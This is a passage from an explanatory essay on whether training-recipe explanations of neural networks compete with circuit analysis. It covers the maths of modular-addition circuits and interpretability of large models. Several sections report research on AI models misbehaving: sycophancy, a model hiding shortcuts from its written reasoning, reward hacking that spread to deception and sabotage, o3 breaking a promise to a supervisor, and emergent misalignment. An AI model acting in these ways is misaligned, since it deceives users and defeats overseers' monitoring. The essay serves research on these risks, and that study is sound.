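If user ratings make up a share w of the total, the frank answer scores 0.8 − 0.3w and the flattering one 0.6 + 0.3w. The frank answer scores higher when w is below one third, so it stays ahead if w rises from 0.2 to 0.3 but falls behind if w rises from 0.3 to 0.4. An engineer who knew both signals and their weights could calculate the threshold for this pair of answers, but a real model can give too many answers for anyone to calculate every threshold in advance.

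The model had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and in trials with a small group of users. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release checks tested specifically for sycophancy. OpenAI knew its recipe and still did not predict the result. But it was able to trace a likely cause within days and undo the change, which is the kind of advantage Lillicrap and Kording claim for recipes.

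#### A penalty in the wrong place

Engineers can also be wrong about which objective they are using. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also applied to the reasoning the model wrote before answering. The model openly discussed shortcuts 61 per cent less often, but this did not mean it took fewer, since the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

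The engineers had intended to penalise taking shortcuts, but the program also penalised writing about them. A model can avoid the second penalty by leaving shortcuts out of its reasoning. Dragan and Popa give the incident as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. People could find the mistake because the true objective was in the code and the logs. Still, a recipe explanation has to start from what the program did, which may differ from what the engineers planned.

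### Data whose effect nobody can see

Olmo 3's pre-training text contains about 6 trillion tokens. Reading it nonstop at 300 tokens a minute would take about 38,000 years. Researchers can search and count things in such a collection, and a few statistics can explain a good deal, as with repetition and copying. But in some cases, someone could read every example carefully and still not know what a model will learn from them.

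In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues demonstrated such a case, which they called subliminal learning. They instructed a language model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything other than correctly formatted numbers, then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on the rest. The second model named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 per cent of the time before this training and more than 60 per cent of the time afterwards. The effect also occurred with other animals and with harmful tendencies.

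The transfer generally failed when the two models came from different families. Cloud and colleagues concluded that it depended on the teacher and the student having started from the same weights, not on a hidden message about owls that any reader could decode from the numbers.

The network that multiplies two weights can show why. Its output for the input 1 is w<sub>1</sub> × w<sub>2</sub>. Let w<sub>1</sub> on its own also set a second output, how strongly the network favours owls, which the student never sees. The teacher starts at (1, 1), and someone raises its first weight to 1.2 to make it favour owls more. Its ordinary output rises from 1 to 1.2. Each student then takes one step of gradient descent to copy that ordinary output, with a step size of 0.25:

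| Network | Weights before | Weights after | Ordinary output after | Change in owl output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | (1, 1) | (1.2, 1) | 1.2 | +0.2 |
| Student with the same start | (1, 1) | (1.1, 1.1) | 1.21 | +0.1 |
| Student with another start | (−1, −1) | (−1.1, −1.1) | 1.21 | −0.1 |

Both students learned from the same example and copy the teacher equally well, but their owl outputs moved in opposite directions.

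The general argument is short. Let d be the small change that turned the starting weights into the teacher's, and let g be the list of slopes of the ordinary output at those starting weights. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about g·d, the dot product of the two lists. One step of copying changes the student's weights by a positive constant times (g·d) × g. The dot product of this change with d is

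constant × (g·d)²

A square cannot be negative, so copying the teacher on any input either moves the student in the teacher's direction or leaves it no further away in that direction. If the student starts elsewhere, its slopes are different, so the result is no longer a square and can have either sign. Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem of this type for a single small step. The theorem does not guarantee that a particular trait will transfer over a long training run, but their experiments show that this can happen.

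The same lists of numbers have different effects on different models, which weakens the hope that a few readable statistics could replace the data in an explanation. It does not weaken recipe explanations themselves, because the recipe includes the starting weights, which explain the difference. But researchers would have to describe the data in relation to the network that learns from them, which they could not do by reading the data alone.

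### The trained objective and the learned goal

A model's learned goal is what its behaviour is directed towards after training. It can differ from the training objective even when training goes as planned.

In a well-known case, a video game agent was rewarded for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran to the right anyway. During training, an agent that headed for the coin and one that headed right would have earned the same reward, so the objective could not distinguish between them.

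#### Changing the goal without changing the outputs

Inoculation prompting, which several groups tested in 2025, shows how much a model's learned behavior can vary while the objective stays the same. Daniel Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on answers that were in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. Ordinarily the model learns to do both. When the researchers included an instruction to speak Spanish in every training prompt and removed it for the test, the model answered mostly in English but still in capitals.

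A simple choice between Spanish and English suggests why. If the model gives Spanish a probability p, the slope of the next-token loss with respect to the score for Spanish is −(1 − p). When p is 0.01, the slope is −0.99, which pushes the weights strongly towards Spanish. If the instruction has already raised p to 0.95, the slope is −0.05. Training then has about a twentieth of the effect, so the model's behaviour without the instruction changes less.

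Anthropic researchers found that a model that learned to cheat on programming tests during reinforcement learning also became more likely to deceive and to sabotage work in other settings. When the researchers stated in the training prompts that cheating was acceptable, most of this wider misbehaviour disappeared, although the reward was the same and the model still cheated. However, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, cite later work in which this method still led to undesirable behaviour.

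The prompts are part of the training data, so a recipe explanation can include them. Such experiments support recipe explanations, since researchers changed one part of the recipe and got roughly the result they expected. But someone who knew only the reward function and which answers had earned rewards could not have told the two models apart.

#### Models that aim at the grader

In reinforcement learning, a grader is the program or model that scores the answers. A model can earn high rewards by doing what its developers intended, or by working out what the grader rewards and doing that. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, call the second reward-seeking. Both kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

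To separate them, the researchers trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented articles and other documents. In one set, the grader rewards completing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, these preferences are swapped. The researchers then measured how differently the two copies behaved. They contrasted the grader's preferences with another authority's because a model that learned only about the grader's might conclude that users shared them. They kept the information out of the prompt because a model might disbelieve it there or recognise a test.

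They applied the method to snapshots from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then could not finish its task without it. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

| Snapshot | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
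| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

On 14 programming tests, the late snapshots also favoured the grader more than the early ones did, but their choices between other authorities changed little. So the trend was not simply towards obeying any authority the documents described.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose leanings they already knew. They trained three models to please the user, the grader or the leadership, and on short programming tasks each model showed its largest difference in favour of the party it was trained to please. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, also describes two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. The difference in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 points in the stronger cheater and changed much less in the weaker one.

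The size of the trend in o3 varied between tests. As a side effect, both sets of documents made the early snapshot break its promise much less often than before, probably because they drew attention to honesty. The comparison between copies should cancel most of this effect, but perhaps not all. Even so, the results are good evidence that the learned goal can drift during training while the developers keep the same kind of objective.

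OpenAI's snapshots are private, so outsiders could not repeat this experiment on them. The developers of Olmo 3 have published snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning, and vigji (2026) tried the experiment on those in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* but did not find the effect. One person's course project is not enough to show whether reward-seeking is common, and Olmo 3 may have had too little reinforcement learning to develop it. More fundamentally, nobody outside OpenAI can list the differences between the two training recipes, so outsiders can't work out which difference matters.

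#### Which traits spread

Some researchers are trying to predict how learned goals change during training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, introduces a framework that breaks down changes in how common a trait is into separate training pressures. It predicts that more varied training with the same amount of computing favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking.

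If 1,000 successful updates are spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, a habit that helps with only one kind gets 10 updates, while a strategy that helps with all of them can get up to 1,000. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even if it was very unlikely at the start. Both predictions depend on how likely each strategy is before reinforcement learning begins, which for a real model depends on pre-training.

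Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe how a trait can spread when the reward does not mention it. For a trait that anyone can judge from the answer alone, they derive

change in the trait's average level = Cov(ω, s)

Here s measures how much of the trait an answer shows, and ω is the answer's probability after the update divided by its probability before. The covariance is positive when answers that show the trait tend to become more probable. The covariance is also a term in the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how a trait's average changes from one generation to the next.

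Suppose a model gives polite and correct answers 30 per cent of the time, polite and wrong ones 20 per cent, blunt and correct ones 20 per cent, and blunt and wrong ones 30 per cent. An update that rewards only correctness multiplies the probability of every correct answer by 1.2 and of every wrong one by 0.8. Polite answers then make up 0.36 + 0.16 = 52 per cent of the total, up from 50, because they were more often correct than blunt ones. The covariance between politeness and the multiplier is 0.52 − 1 × 0.50 = 0.02, which equals the 2-point rise.

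In their main test of behaviour, Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question included a hint that a person had suggested a certain answer, but the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time learned to follow almost every wrong hint in the test. The equation closely matched this change.

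The close match shows only that the researchers could estimate the two sides of the equation accurately from samples, because the equation is true by definition and they calculated ω by comparing each snapshot with the next one. They did not forecast the change from the recipe. The experiment is also an imperfect example of a trait that spreads by association. With four options, copying a hint that is right half the time earns twice as much reward as guessing, so training directly rewarded copying. The experiment still shows how a correct and fully known reward can produce a model that follows bad advice.

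### Repeating a training run

The third claim, that researchers can repeat training with one ingredient changed, depends on what they can afford. A common estimate is that pre-training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. The following costs assume a chip that performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. They leave out staff, failed runs and post-training.

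| Run | Operations | One run | 50 random seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPEN-1B (1.61 billion parameters, 400 billion tokens) | 3.9 × 10<sup>21</sup> | $5,400 | $270,000 |
| The size of the larger Olmo 3 (32 billion parameters, 6 trillion tokens) | 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | $1.6 million | $80 million |
| A very large run | 10<sup>26</sup> | $140 million | $7 billion |

Huang and colleagues trained small recurrent networks with 50 seeds, but nobody is likely to do the same with the largest language models. Developers typically have one full run of each training recipe, much as biologists have one history of life on Earth, so they can't tell which of the model's properties would have changed with another seed.

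Some properties might vary widely between training runs. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained a model with 2 billion parameters in 60 runs. After each answer, the program prompted the model for the reward it would give itself and used that number. All the runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order. By the end, some models claimed human-like feelings, one type professed party loyalty and others wrote strings of hyphenated words. Zhong calls this a toy project, and the method probably exaggerates the variation, because a model that sets its own reward can reinforce any small accident, whereas a fixed grader would correct many of them. But learned reward models and user ratings are less fixed than a program that checks arithmetic, so their effects could also depend on chance.

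One way to study a large run with less computing than repeating it is to train small models and extrapolate. This works well for certain quantities. Simon and colleagues mention laws that help engineers divide computing between model size and data, and methods for transferring the step size from small models to large ones. Extrapolation is riskier for learned goals. For example, a small model that cannot represent its grader cannot seek the grader's approval, so its good behaviour would be no evidence about a larger model. Simon and colleagues expect a theory of realistic training to fail in many small-scale cases, and presumably conclusions drawn from small-scale cases can also fail for realistic training.

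The other substitute is to repeat only the last stages of training. Fine-tuning a finished model takes a tiny fraction of the compute needed to pre-train it, so Tan, Cloud and Soubki and their colleagues could each compare several versions of a single model. Such experiments show how one change to post-training affects that model, but not what would have happened after a different pre-training run. Subliminal learning suggests that the starting weights can matter.

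A transformer's recipe is therefore much better known than a brain's, but the advantage shrinks from left to right in the table below. "Specified" means that someone wrote the component down. "Understood" means that researchers can predict how it affects the trained system.

| Component | System | Specified | Recorded | Alterable | Understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Brain | No | No | In artificial tasks | A few cases, such as thirst |
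| | Open model | Yes, partly as networks | Yes | Yes | The formula, but often not the learned goal |
| | Closed model | By the developer | By the developer | By the developer | No better than in open models |
| Architecture | Brain | No | In part | Crudely | In part |
| | Open model | Yes | Yes | Yes, at the cost of a new run | In part |
| | Closed model | By the developer | By the developer | By the developer, at great cost | In part |
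| Learning rule and starting point | Brain | No | A few connections at a time | Crudely | Very little |
| | Open model | Yes | In snapshots | Yes, at the cost of a new run | In small networks |
| | Closed model | By the developer | By the developer, in snapshots | By the developer, at great cost | In small networks |
| Data | Brain | No | Rarely | Within limits | Very little |
| | Open model | Yes | Yes | Yes | A few statistics |
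| | Closed model | By the developer | By the developer | By the developer | A few statistics, mostly from other models |

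## Whether recipe explanations compete with circuit analysis

The strongest reason to see the two kinds of explanation as rivals is Lillicrap and Kording's premise that a capable network's weights have no compact description. If they are right, and if people need compact descriptions to understand things, then circuit researchers can succeed with toy networks but not with large ones. A circuit would still answer a question that a recipe does not, but this would hardly matter if nobody could ever complete the answer for a large network.

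One reply to this argument is that people can understand a system part by part even if its full description is long. Circuit researchers usually study one behaviour at a time, so they need short descriptions only of the behaviours people care about. This reply fails if a network's behaviours are so entangled that nobody can describe one without describing the rest. Pointing out that "how" and "why" are different questions does not answer the argument.

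Researchers have developed both recipe explanations and circuit analyses for modular addition in more detail than for almost any other task, so it is the best task for studying how the two interact.

### How a small transformer adds

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, so that 113 counts as 0 and 114 as 1. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. Their learning rule included weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

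The network's method is easier to follow on a clock face with 12 hours. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. The angles add up to 420 degrees, which is the same direction as 60 degrees, the angle for 2. The network stores cosines and sines instead of angles, so it takes a few more steps:

1. It looks up the cosine and sine of each number's angle. These are 0 and −1 for 9, and −0.87 and 0.5 for 5.
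2. The attention heads and the perceptron multiply and combine them, using two formulas from school trigonometry: cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, and sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b. The results are 0.5 and 0.87, the cosine and sine of 60 degrees.
3. For every possible answer c, the output weights compute a score equal to cos(a + b − c). The score is 1 for the right answer, 2, and 0.87 for its neighbours, 1 and 3.

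That lead is too small to be reliable. The network enlarges it by also arranging the numbers around the circle in other orders. If each number is 150 degrees after the last instead of 30, the neighbours 1 and 3 score −0.87. When the two sets of scores are added, the right answer scores 2, its neighbours score 0, and its closest rivals, the numbers 0 and 4, score 1.

The frequency of an arrangement is its step size divided by the smallest possible step. Nanda and colleagues' network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With frequency 1 alone, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998. If the network's five frequencies count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbours about −2.

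The evidence for this account is unusually good. A formula with a single frequency accounted for over 85 per cent of the variance in 433 of the perceptron's 512 units. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's output greatly increased the loss, while keeping only those five reduced the loss by 70 per cent.

Nanda and colleagues then used the circuit to study the training run, a case of grokking in which accuracy on unseen pairs suddenly rose after about 10,000 passes through the data. They measured how well each snapshot of the network did with only the five frequencies, and how badly it did without them. They found that the circuit had started to form after about 1,400 passes and was in place by about 9,400. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as weight decay removed the memorised answers. Knowing the circuit thus corrected the conclusion someone would draw from accuracy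 alone, that the network learned to add when its accuracy rose.

### One algorithm or two

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this method the Clock in *The Clock and the Pizza* and described an alternative, the Pizza. A network using the Pizza also places the numbers around a circle, but then takes the midpoint between the two being added. The midpoint of 9 and 5 lies in the direction of 7 on the clock face, or 210 degrees. Doubling that angle gives 420 degrees, which is again the angle for 2. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to identify the line. It can do this approximately with absolute values, which are easier for a perceptron to compute than products.

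The Pizza fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 9 and 3 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 10 and 4, although the sums differ. More generally, the score is

|cos((a − b)/2)| × cos(a + b − c)

so the network is less confident when its two inputs are far apart. Using several circles helps, because numbers that are opposite on one are closer together on another. In one network, a single circle gave 33 per cent accuracy and three gave 91 per cent.

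Zhong and colleagues could influence which method appeared by changing the architecture. Networks with ordinary attention tended to use the Clock, while those that attended equally to every position tended to use the Pizza. Wider networks needed a larger share of ordinary attention to use the Clock. Many networks used neither method. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy arranged the numbers in circles, although the researchers' criterion for a circle was strict.

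McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later argued, in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, that the two methods are versions of a single procedure. In this procedure, each frequency narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and only one candidate belongs to every set. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

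Much the same group then examined two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one as an example of the Clock and the other of the Pizza (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025, *On the geometry and topology of representations*). In both networks, the sums entering the perceptron's units formed the disc of midpoints that the Pizza predicts. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice.

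This is strong evidence about what the perceptron receives, but it does not remove the difference that Zhong and colleagues measured at the output. The score for the right answer depended heavily on the distance between the two numbers in the Pizza network and much less in the Clock network. The number of algorithms seems to depend on the level of description. Even with complete access to small networks, researchers disagree about what they compute.

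A similar dispute arose over reorderings of a list, a task with a mathematical structure like that of addition. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended Nanda and colleagues' approach to such tasks. According to McCracken and colleagues, other researchers later examined networks trained on reorderings under identical conditions and found a different mechanism.

### Deriving the waves from the recipe

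Nanda and colleagues' circuit does not explain why training produces waves instead of, say, a table of sums. Part of the answer is that waves suit this kind of network. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down a formula for the weights of a two-layer network without attention that adds with no training at all. It therefore passes, for this one task, Lillicrap and Kording's test of building a network directly. Unit k has weights

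cos(2πkn/p + φ<sub>1</sub>) and cos(2πkm/p + φ<sub>2</sub>)

for the inputs n and m, where p is the modulus. It adds them, squares the sum and passes the result on with the weight cos(2πkq/p + φ<sub>3</sub>) for each answer q. The angles φ are random except that φ<sub>1</sub> + φ<sub>2</sub> = φ<sub>3</sub>. Squaring produces a wave that depends on n + m, as well as several unwanted waves, which cancel out when the network has enough units. Gradient descent found nearly the same weights, with better-chosen angles.

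The formula shows that waves are one solution, but other weights can also fit every example. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) showed why training should produce waves rather than these alternatives. A network's margin is the smallest gap, across all examples, between the right answer's score and the highest wrong answer's score. An earlier theorem implies that when the penalty on large weights is very small, the network with the lowest penalised loss has nearly the largest margin possible for weights of its overall size.

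Morwani and colleagues proved that a unit contributes most to the margin if it has a single frequency. Each unit has three lists of weights, one for each input and one for the output, and each list can be written as a sum of waves. The unit's contribution is proportional to

Σ<sub>k</sub> (strength of frequency k in list 1) × (in list 2) × (in list 3)

provided that the waves are aligned. The size penalty limits the sum of the squared strengths. Suppose this sum is 1 for each list. A unit that puts everything into one frequency contributes 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. If it divides its strength equally between two, each strength is 0.71 and the contribution is 2 × 0.71³, or about 0.71.

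They also proved that the best network must use every frequency, of which there are 56 for a modulus of 113. If all 56 count equally, the right answer scores 56 and every wrong answer scores exactly −0.5.

But Nanda and colleagues' transformer used only five frequencies. The theorem is about a simpler network, with one hidden layer, units that square their summed inputs, an unusual penalty on the size of the weights, and training on every pair of input numbers. McCracken and colleagues found that adding either a second hidden layer or learned vectors for the input numbers greatly reduced the number of frequencies. They also derived a formula for how many randomly chosen frequencies are enough. When the modulus is 113, six give a 90 per cent chance that every wrong answer scores at least a tenth lower than the right one, and 13 are enough when the modulus is about a million.

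#### From the data to the frequencies

Two papers from 2026 study the course of training instead of its end point. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the frequencies within each unit of a two-layer network compete during training. The frequency that starts strongest and best aligned grows fastest and comes to dominate, so the random starting weights determine which frequency each unit ends up with.

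This proof assumes that waves are the right way to describe the weights. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) instead derives the waves from statistics of the training data. If the first number is fixed at 3, the right answer is always the second number moved three places around the circle. Moving a wave around the circle keeps its frequency the same and multiplies the wave by a constant (a complex number that records the change in angle). Waves are the only patterns for which every such move is just multiplication by a constant. When the weights are small, the gradient depends on the data mainly through these moves, so each frequency grows almost independently of the others.

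In this theory, weight decay sets a threshold that a frequency must overcome to survive. Wang and colleagues tested different amounts on data in which 10 per cent of the training answers were wrong:

| Weight decay | Correct training examples | Wrong training examples | Unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | learned | memorised | all wrong |
| 0.0001 | learned | memorised | nearly all right |
| 0.0005 | learned | forgotten | nearly all right |
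| 0.001 | training fails | training fails | training fails |

One setting of the learning rule, weight decay, therefore determined whether the network memorised or learned to add. This does not hold for every recipe, since Gromov's networks, which used a squared-error loss, learned to add without any weight decay.

#### What each account contributed

Researchers found the circuit by inspecting trained networks before anyone had derived its waves from the recipe. A blog post had already described the circuit when papers by Nanda and colleagues and by Gromov appeared in January 2023. Later that year, Morwani and colleagues set out to explain it. Wang and colleagues' theory does not assume waves, but they too knew the result they needed to reach.

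Each account now makes predictions that the other does not. From the circuit, researchers can predict which changes to a finished network will destroy its ability to add. The recipe theories predict how the result depends on the starting weights and on weight decay, and researchers can also apply them to new tasks. Wang and colleagues used theirs to predict the frequencies that a network would learn for XOR, an operation that compares two binary numbers digit by digit, and found them in the trained network. This result is better evidence for the theory than its success with addition, because the answer for addition was already known.

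Modular arithmetic also shows that a network can look more complicated than it is. Gromov could not find a formula for modular multiplication, and earlier analyses suggested that networks multiply using a dense mixture of all frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found a much simpler description by relabelling the numbers. Modulo 7, for example, every number except 0 is a power of 3. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Multiplying the numbers therefore means adding their exponents. The network's weights contain a few clean waves when the numbers are labelled by their exponents.

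This weakens the argument that a network has no compact description just because nobody has found one. But the task was favourable, because a single rule determines all 12,769 answers and mathematicians had already developed the theory of waves that the explanation needs. No comparable theory exists for facts about balloons. Nanda and colleagues warn that their analysis took a lot of manual work, that their measures are specific to one task in small networks, and that larger models use more circuits for harder problems. Waves also appear in large language models that do arithmetic, as *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) notes, but arithmetic is a tiny part of what those models do.

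### Bad code and bad characters

A language model provides a harder test. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant responds to coding requests with insecure code without mentioning the flaws. The model then also misbehaved in conversations unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model never did. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. Experts surveyed before publication found the result highly unexpected, even though the recipe and the fine-tuning data could be described in a sentence.

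Changing the training data revealed part of the cause. When the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the fine-tuned model did not become misaligned, even though the code was just as insecure. So the misalignment depends on what the examples suggest about the assistant as well as on what the code does.

In the 2025 paper *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI researchers then looked for the effect inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into features much as a crosscoder does, and found several features that were more active in GPT-4o after fine-tuning. The most important one responds strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Amplifying this "toxic persona" feature made the original model misbehave, and suppressing it in fine-tuned models reduced their misbehaviour.

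The two approaches have different uses:

| Task | By changing or inspecting the training | By examining the model's internals |
|---|---|---|
| Predict | Expect less misalignment if the examples give an innocent reason for the bad code | Use the persona feature's activity to tell which fine-tuned models will misbehave |
| Detect | Search the fine-tuning data for bad answers | Find raised activity, sometimes before behavioural tests find misalignment |
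| Repair | Fine-tune on a few hundred harmless examples | Suppress the feature while the model is running |

As a repair, further training changes the weights permanently, but in ways nobody has specified. Suppressing a feature is more targeted, but it has to continue whenever the model is in use, and it may disrupt harmless uses of the feature, such as writing a villain's dialogue.

Neither explanation is complete. The persona feature explains how training on insecure code can affect answers about philosophy, since both draw on the same internal representation of a bad character. It does not explain why gradient descent strengthened a general feature when a narrow habit of writing bad code would also have fitted the data. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues studied this question in models fine-tuned on bad medical advice. They could train a model to give bad advice only about medicine,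 but they had to penalise changes to its behaviour on other topics. For weight changes of the same size, general misalignment gave a lower training loss than the narrow kind. The explanation of the waves is similar, because there too training favours the solution that achieves more with smaller weights.

Explaining where the persona feature came from also requires examining the pre-training text, which contains many characters who are bad in more than one way. Researchers found the feature by looking inside the model, but finding it let them ask a much more specific question about training.

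### What a finished network can hide

Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop during training, thinks most circuit researchers are wrong to start from the finished model. Saphra's *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023) compares people who look only at finished models to Europeans before Darwin, who believed that a bird with a cuckoo's egg in its nest was a gracious host. Biologists who know how the cuckoo evolved see that the bird has been tricked. Saphra argues that an appealing explanation of part of a network may likewise be wrong if nobody has checked how that part developed.

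Some parts of a trained network may be vestigial, like the human tailbone. Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), an interview with Saphra, gives an example from image classifiers. Some units in these networks respond strongly to a single class, such as cats, but the networks performed better when researchers prevented such units from forming during training.

Causal analysis of the finished network only partly solves this problem. Switching off a unit may damage the network's French because the unit handles French, or because it interacts with many other parts. Hu and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in zebra finches. Temporarily silencing one brain region immediately stops a finch from singing, but a finch recovers its song after permanent damage to the same region. Temporary silencing shows that the region matters at that moment, but not what it does.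 Later components of a language model can also partly compensate when researchers remove an attention head.

Saphra's remedy, which takes little effort, is to repeat the analysis on several snapshots from training and see whether the structure and the ability it supposedly explains appear together. Saphra once had to do this with text classifiers that fell into distinct clusters, each of which handled new examples differently. One cluster might have contained models that were learning more slowly and would later join the other. The snapshots showed that some models did move to the better cluster, but others became more firmly settled in their own.

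The pizza networks show both the value and the limits of this advice. One of them contained three extra circles that contributed little to its answers. Zhong and colleagues suspect that these circles helped with pairs of opposite numbers early in training, before weight decay made the circles unimportant. They could discover that the circles were nearly useless by testing the finished network, but they would need its training history to confirm why the circles are there.

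Saphra accepts that some claims can be made without knowing a model's training history, and that observing training cannot replace experiments. The stronger argument for studying training is that a mechanism found in one trained model may be missing from the next, so findings about the first may not predict how the second works.

Ge and colleagues, who tracked features across snapshots of language models, show that circuit tools can be part of the remedy. Some features existed at random initialisation and gradually decayed, while most of the others began to form at around step 1,000. Feature directions before and after that point were nearly at right angles, so a researcher who looked for a feature's final direction in an early snapshot could have missed the feature. More complex features tended to appear later, but the correlation was moderate (0.31) and rested on 100 features whose complexity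 a language model had rated.

### Physics, biology and psychology

Simon and colleagues want a theory of training, which they call learning mechanics and compare to physics. They see mechanistic interpretability as the biology of neural networks and the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals as its psychology. In this analogy, biology lies between physics and psychology and connects them.

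In emergent misalignment, psychology studies the model's new personality and biology studies the persona feature. A physics of learning would have to explain why gradient descent strengthens that feature more readily than a narrow habit. At present there is at most an outline of an explanation, based on the size of the weight changes.

Simon and colleagues think physics can help biology in two ways. It can explain how mechanisms form, and it can test assumptions that circuit researchers usually take for granted:

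- Features are directions in the space of activations.
- Each feature or circuit belongs to a limited set of components.
- Only a few features matter for any one input.
- Complicated computations are built from simpler ones.

A theory of training might show when these are true. Circuit researchers also help theorists by finding phenomena that the theorists then try to derive. Simon and colleagues give the waves in modular addition as one example, and the history supports them.

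The analogy is weaker for large models. Biologists can rely on established physics, while learning mechanics is only beginning. Simon and colleagues concede that their theory would be too low-level to deal with meaning on its own. They also call mechanistic interpretability "largely a qualitative science" that depends more on human judgement than on mathematical laws. So for most behaviours of a large model, neither field can yet help the other much.

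### How far circuit analysis has come in large models

Since Lillicrap and Kording's paper in 2019, researchers have explained parts of much larger networks. In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, then a commercial model. They approximated the model's multilayer perceptrons with a more readable set of features and traced how these features influenced one another on particular inputs.

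When prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas, which led to the answer, Austin. Replacing these with features for California changed the answer to Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model worked out the intermediate step and did not merely recall a link between Dallas and Austin.

The model's method for adding 36 and 59 was partly like modular addition. One group of features estimated the size of the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the usual method of carrying the one. Neither this explanation nor the next-token objective would have revealed the method it used.

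Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It did not explain why attention heads attend where they do, and even the successful cases captured only part of the mechanism. The readable features were also an imperfect substitute for the real ones. In a companion study of an 18-layer model, the model built from these features predicted the same next token as the original about half the time.

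The features themselves are open to doubt. Hu and colleagues point out that a model's activity can be divided up in ways other than the features a sparse autoencoder finds. Autoencoders trained separately on the same activations can find different features, even when the features cover much the same space. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that simpler methods were better than sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful requests, and gave autoencoders a lower priority. Simon and colleagues describe a wider split between researchers who still hope for a full explanation of networks and those who mainly want tools for particular problems.

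This record counts against the strongest form of the 2019 pessimism. Some behaviours of large models have short, testable descriptions, so incompressible weights do not make circuit research hopeless. But nobody has come close to describing a whole model, and the behaviours explained so far may be the easy ones. Simon and colleagues still cite distinguishing dogs from cats as a function that nobody can write down mathematically. Lillicrap and Kording could reasonably reply that explaining a model's behaviour on a quarter of short, chosen prompts is roughly what they expected.

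Researchers can also change the recipe to make circuits easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained small language models in which nearly all the weights had to be zero. For simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss. The sparse models need far more compute to train than ordinary models of similar ability, and the researchers had not managed to scale them beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping them readable. But they chose the recipe to get circuits they could understand, which does not fit the idea that recipe explanations and circuit analysis are rivals.

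### Where they still compete

The two approaches compete for people and computing power. An interpretability team can spend its budget on training 50 small models with different data or on examining one large model in detail. Lillicrap and Kording's recommendation is most persuasive as advice about this choice. Researchers who want to know how to build a better model, or which property of the data causes a problem, will usually learn more from varying the training. If they have to decide whether one existing model is safe to release, they can't rely on what such recipes usually produce, so examining the model's internals becomes more valuable.

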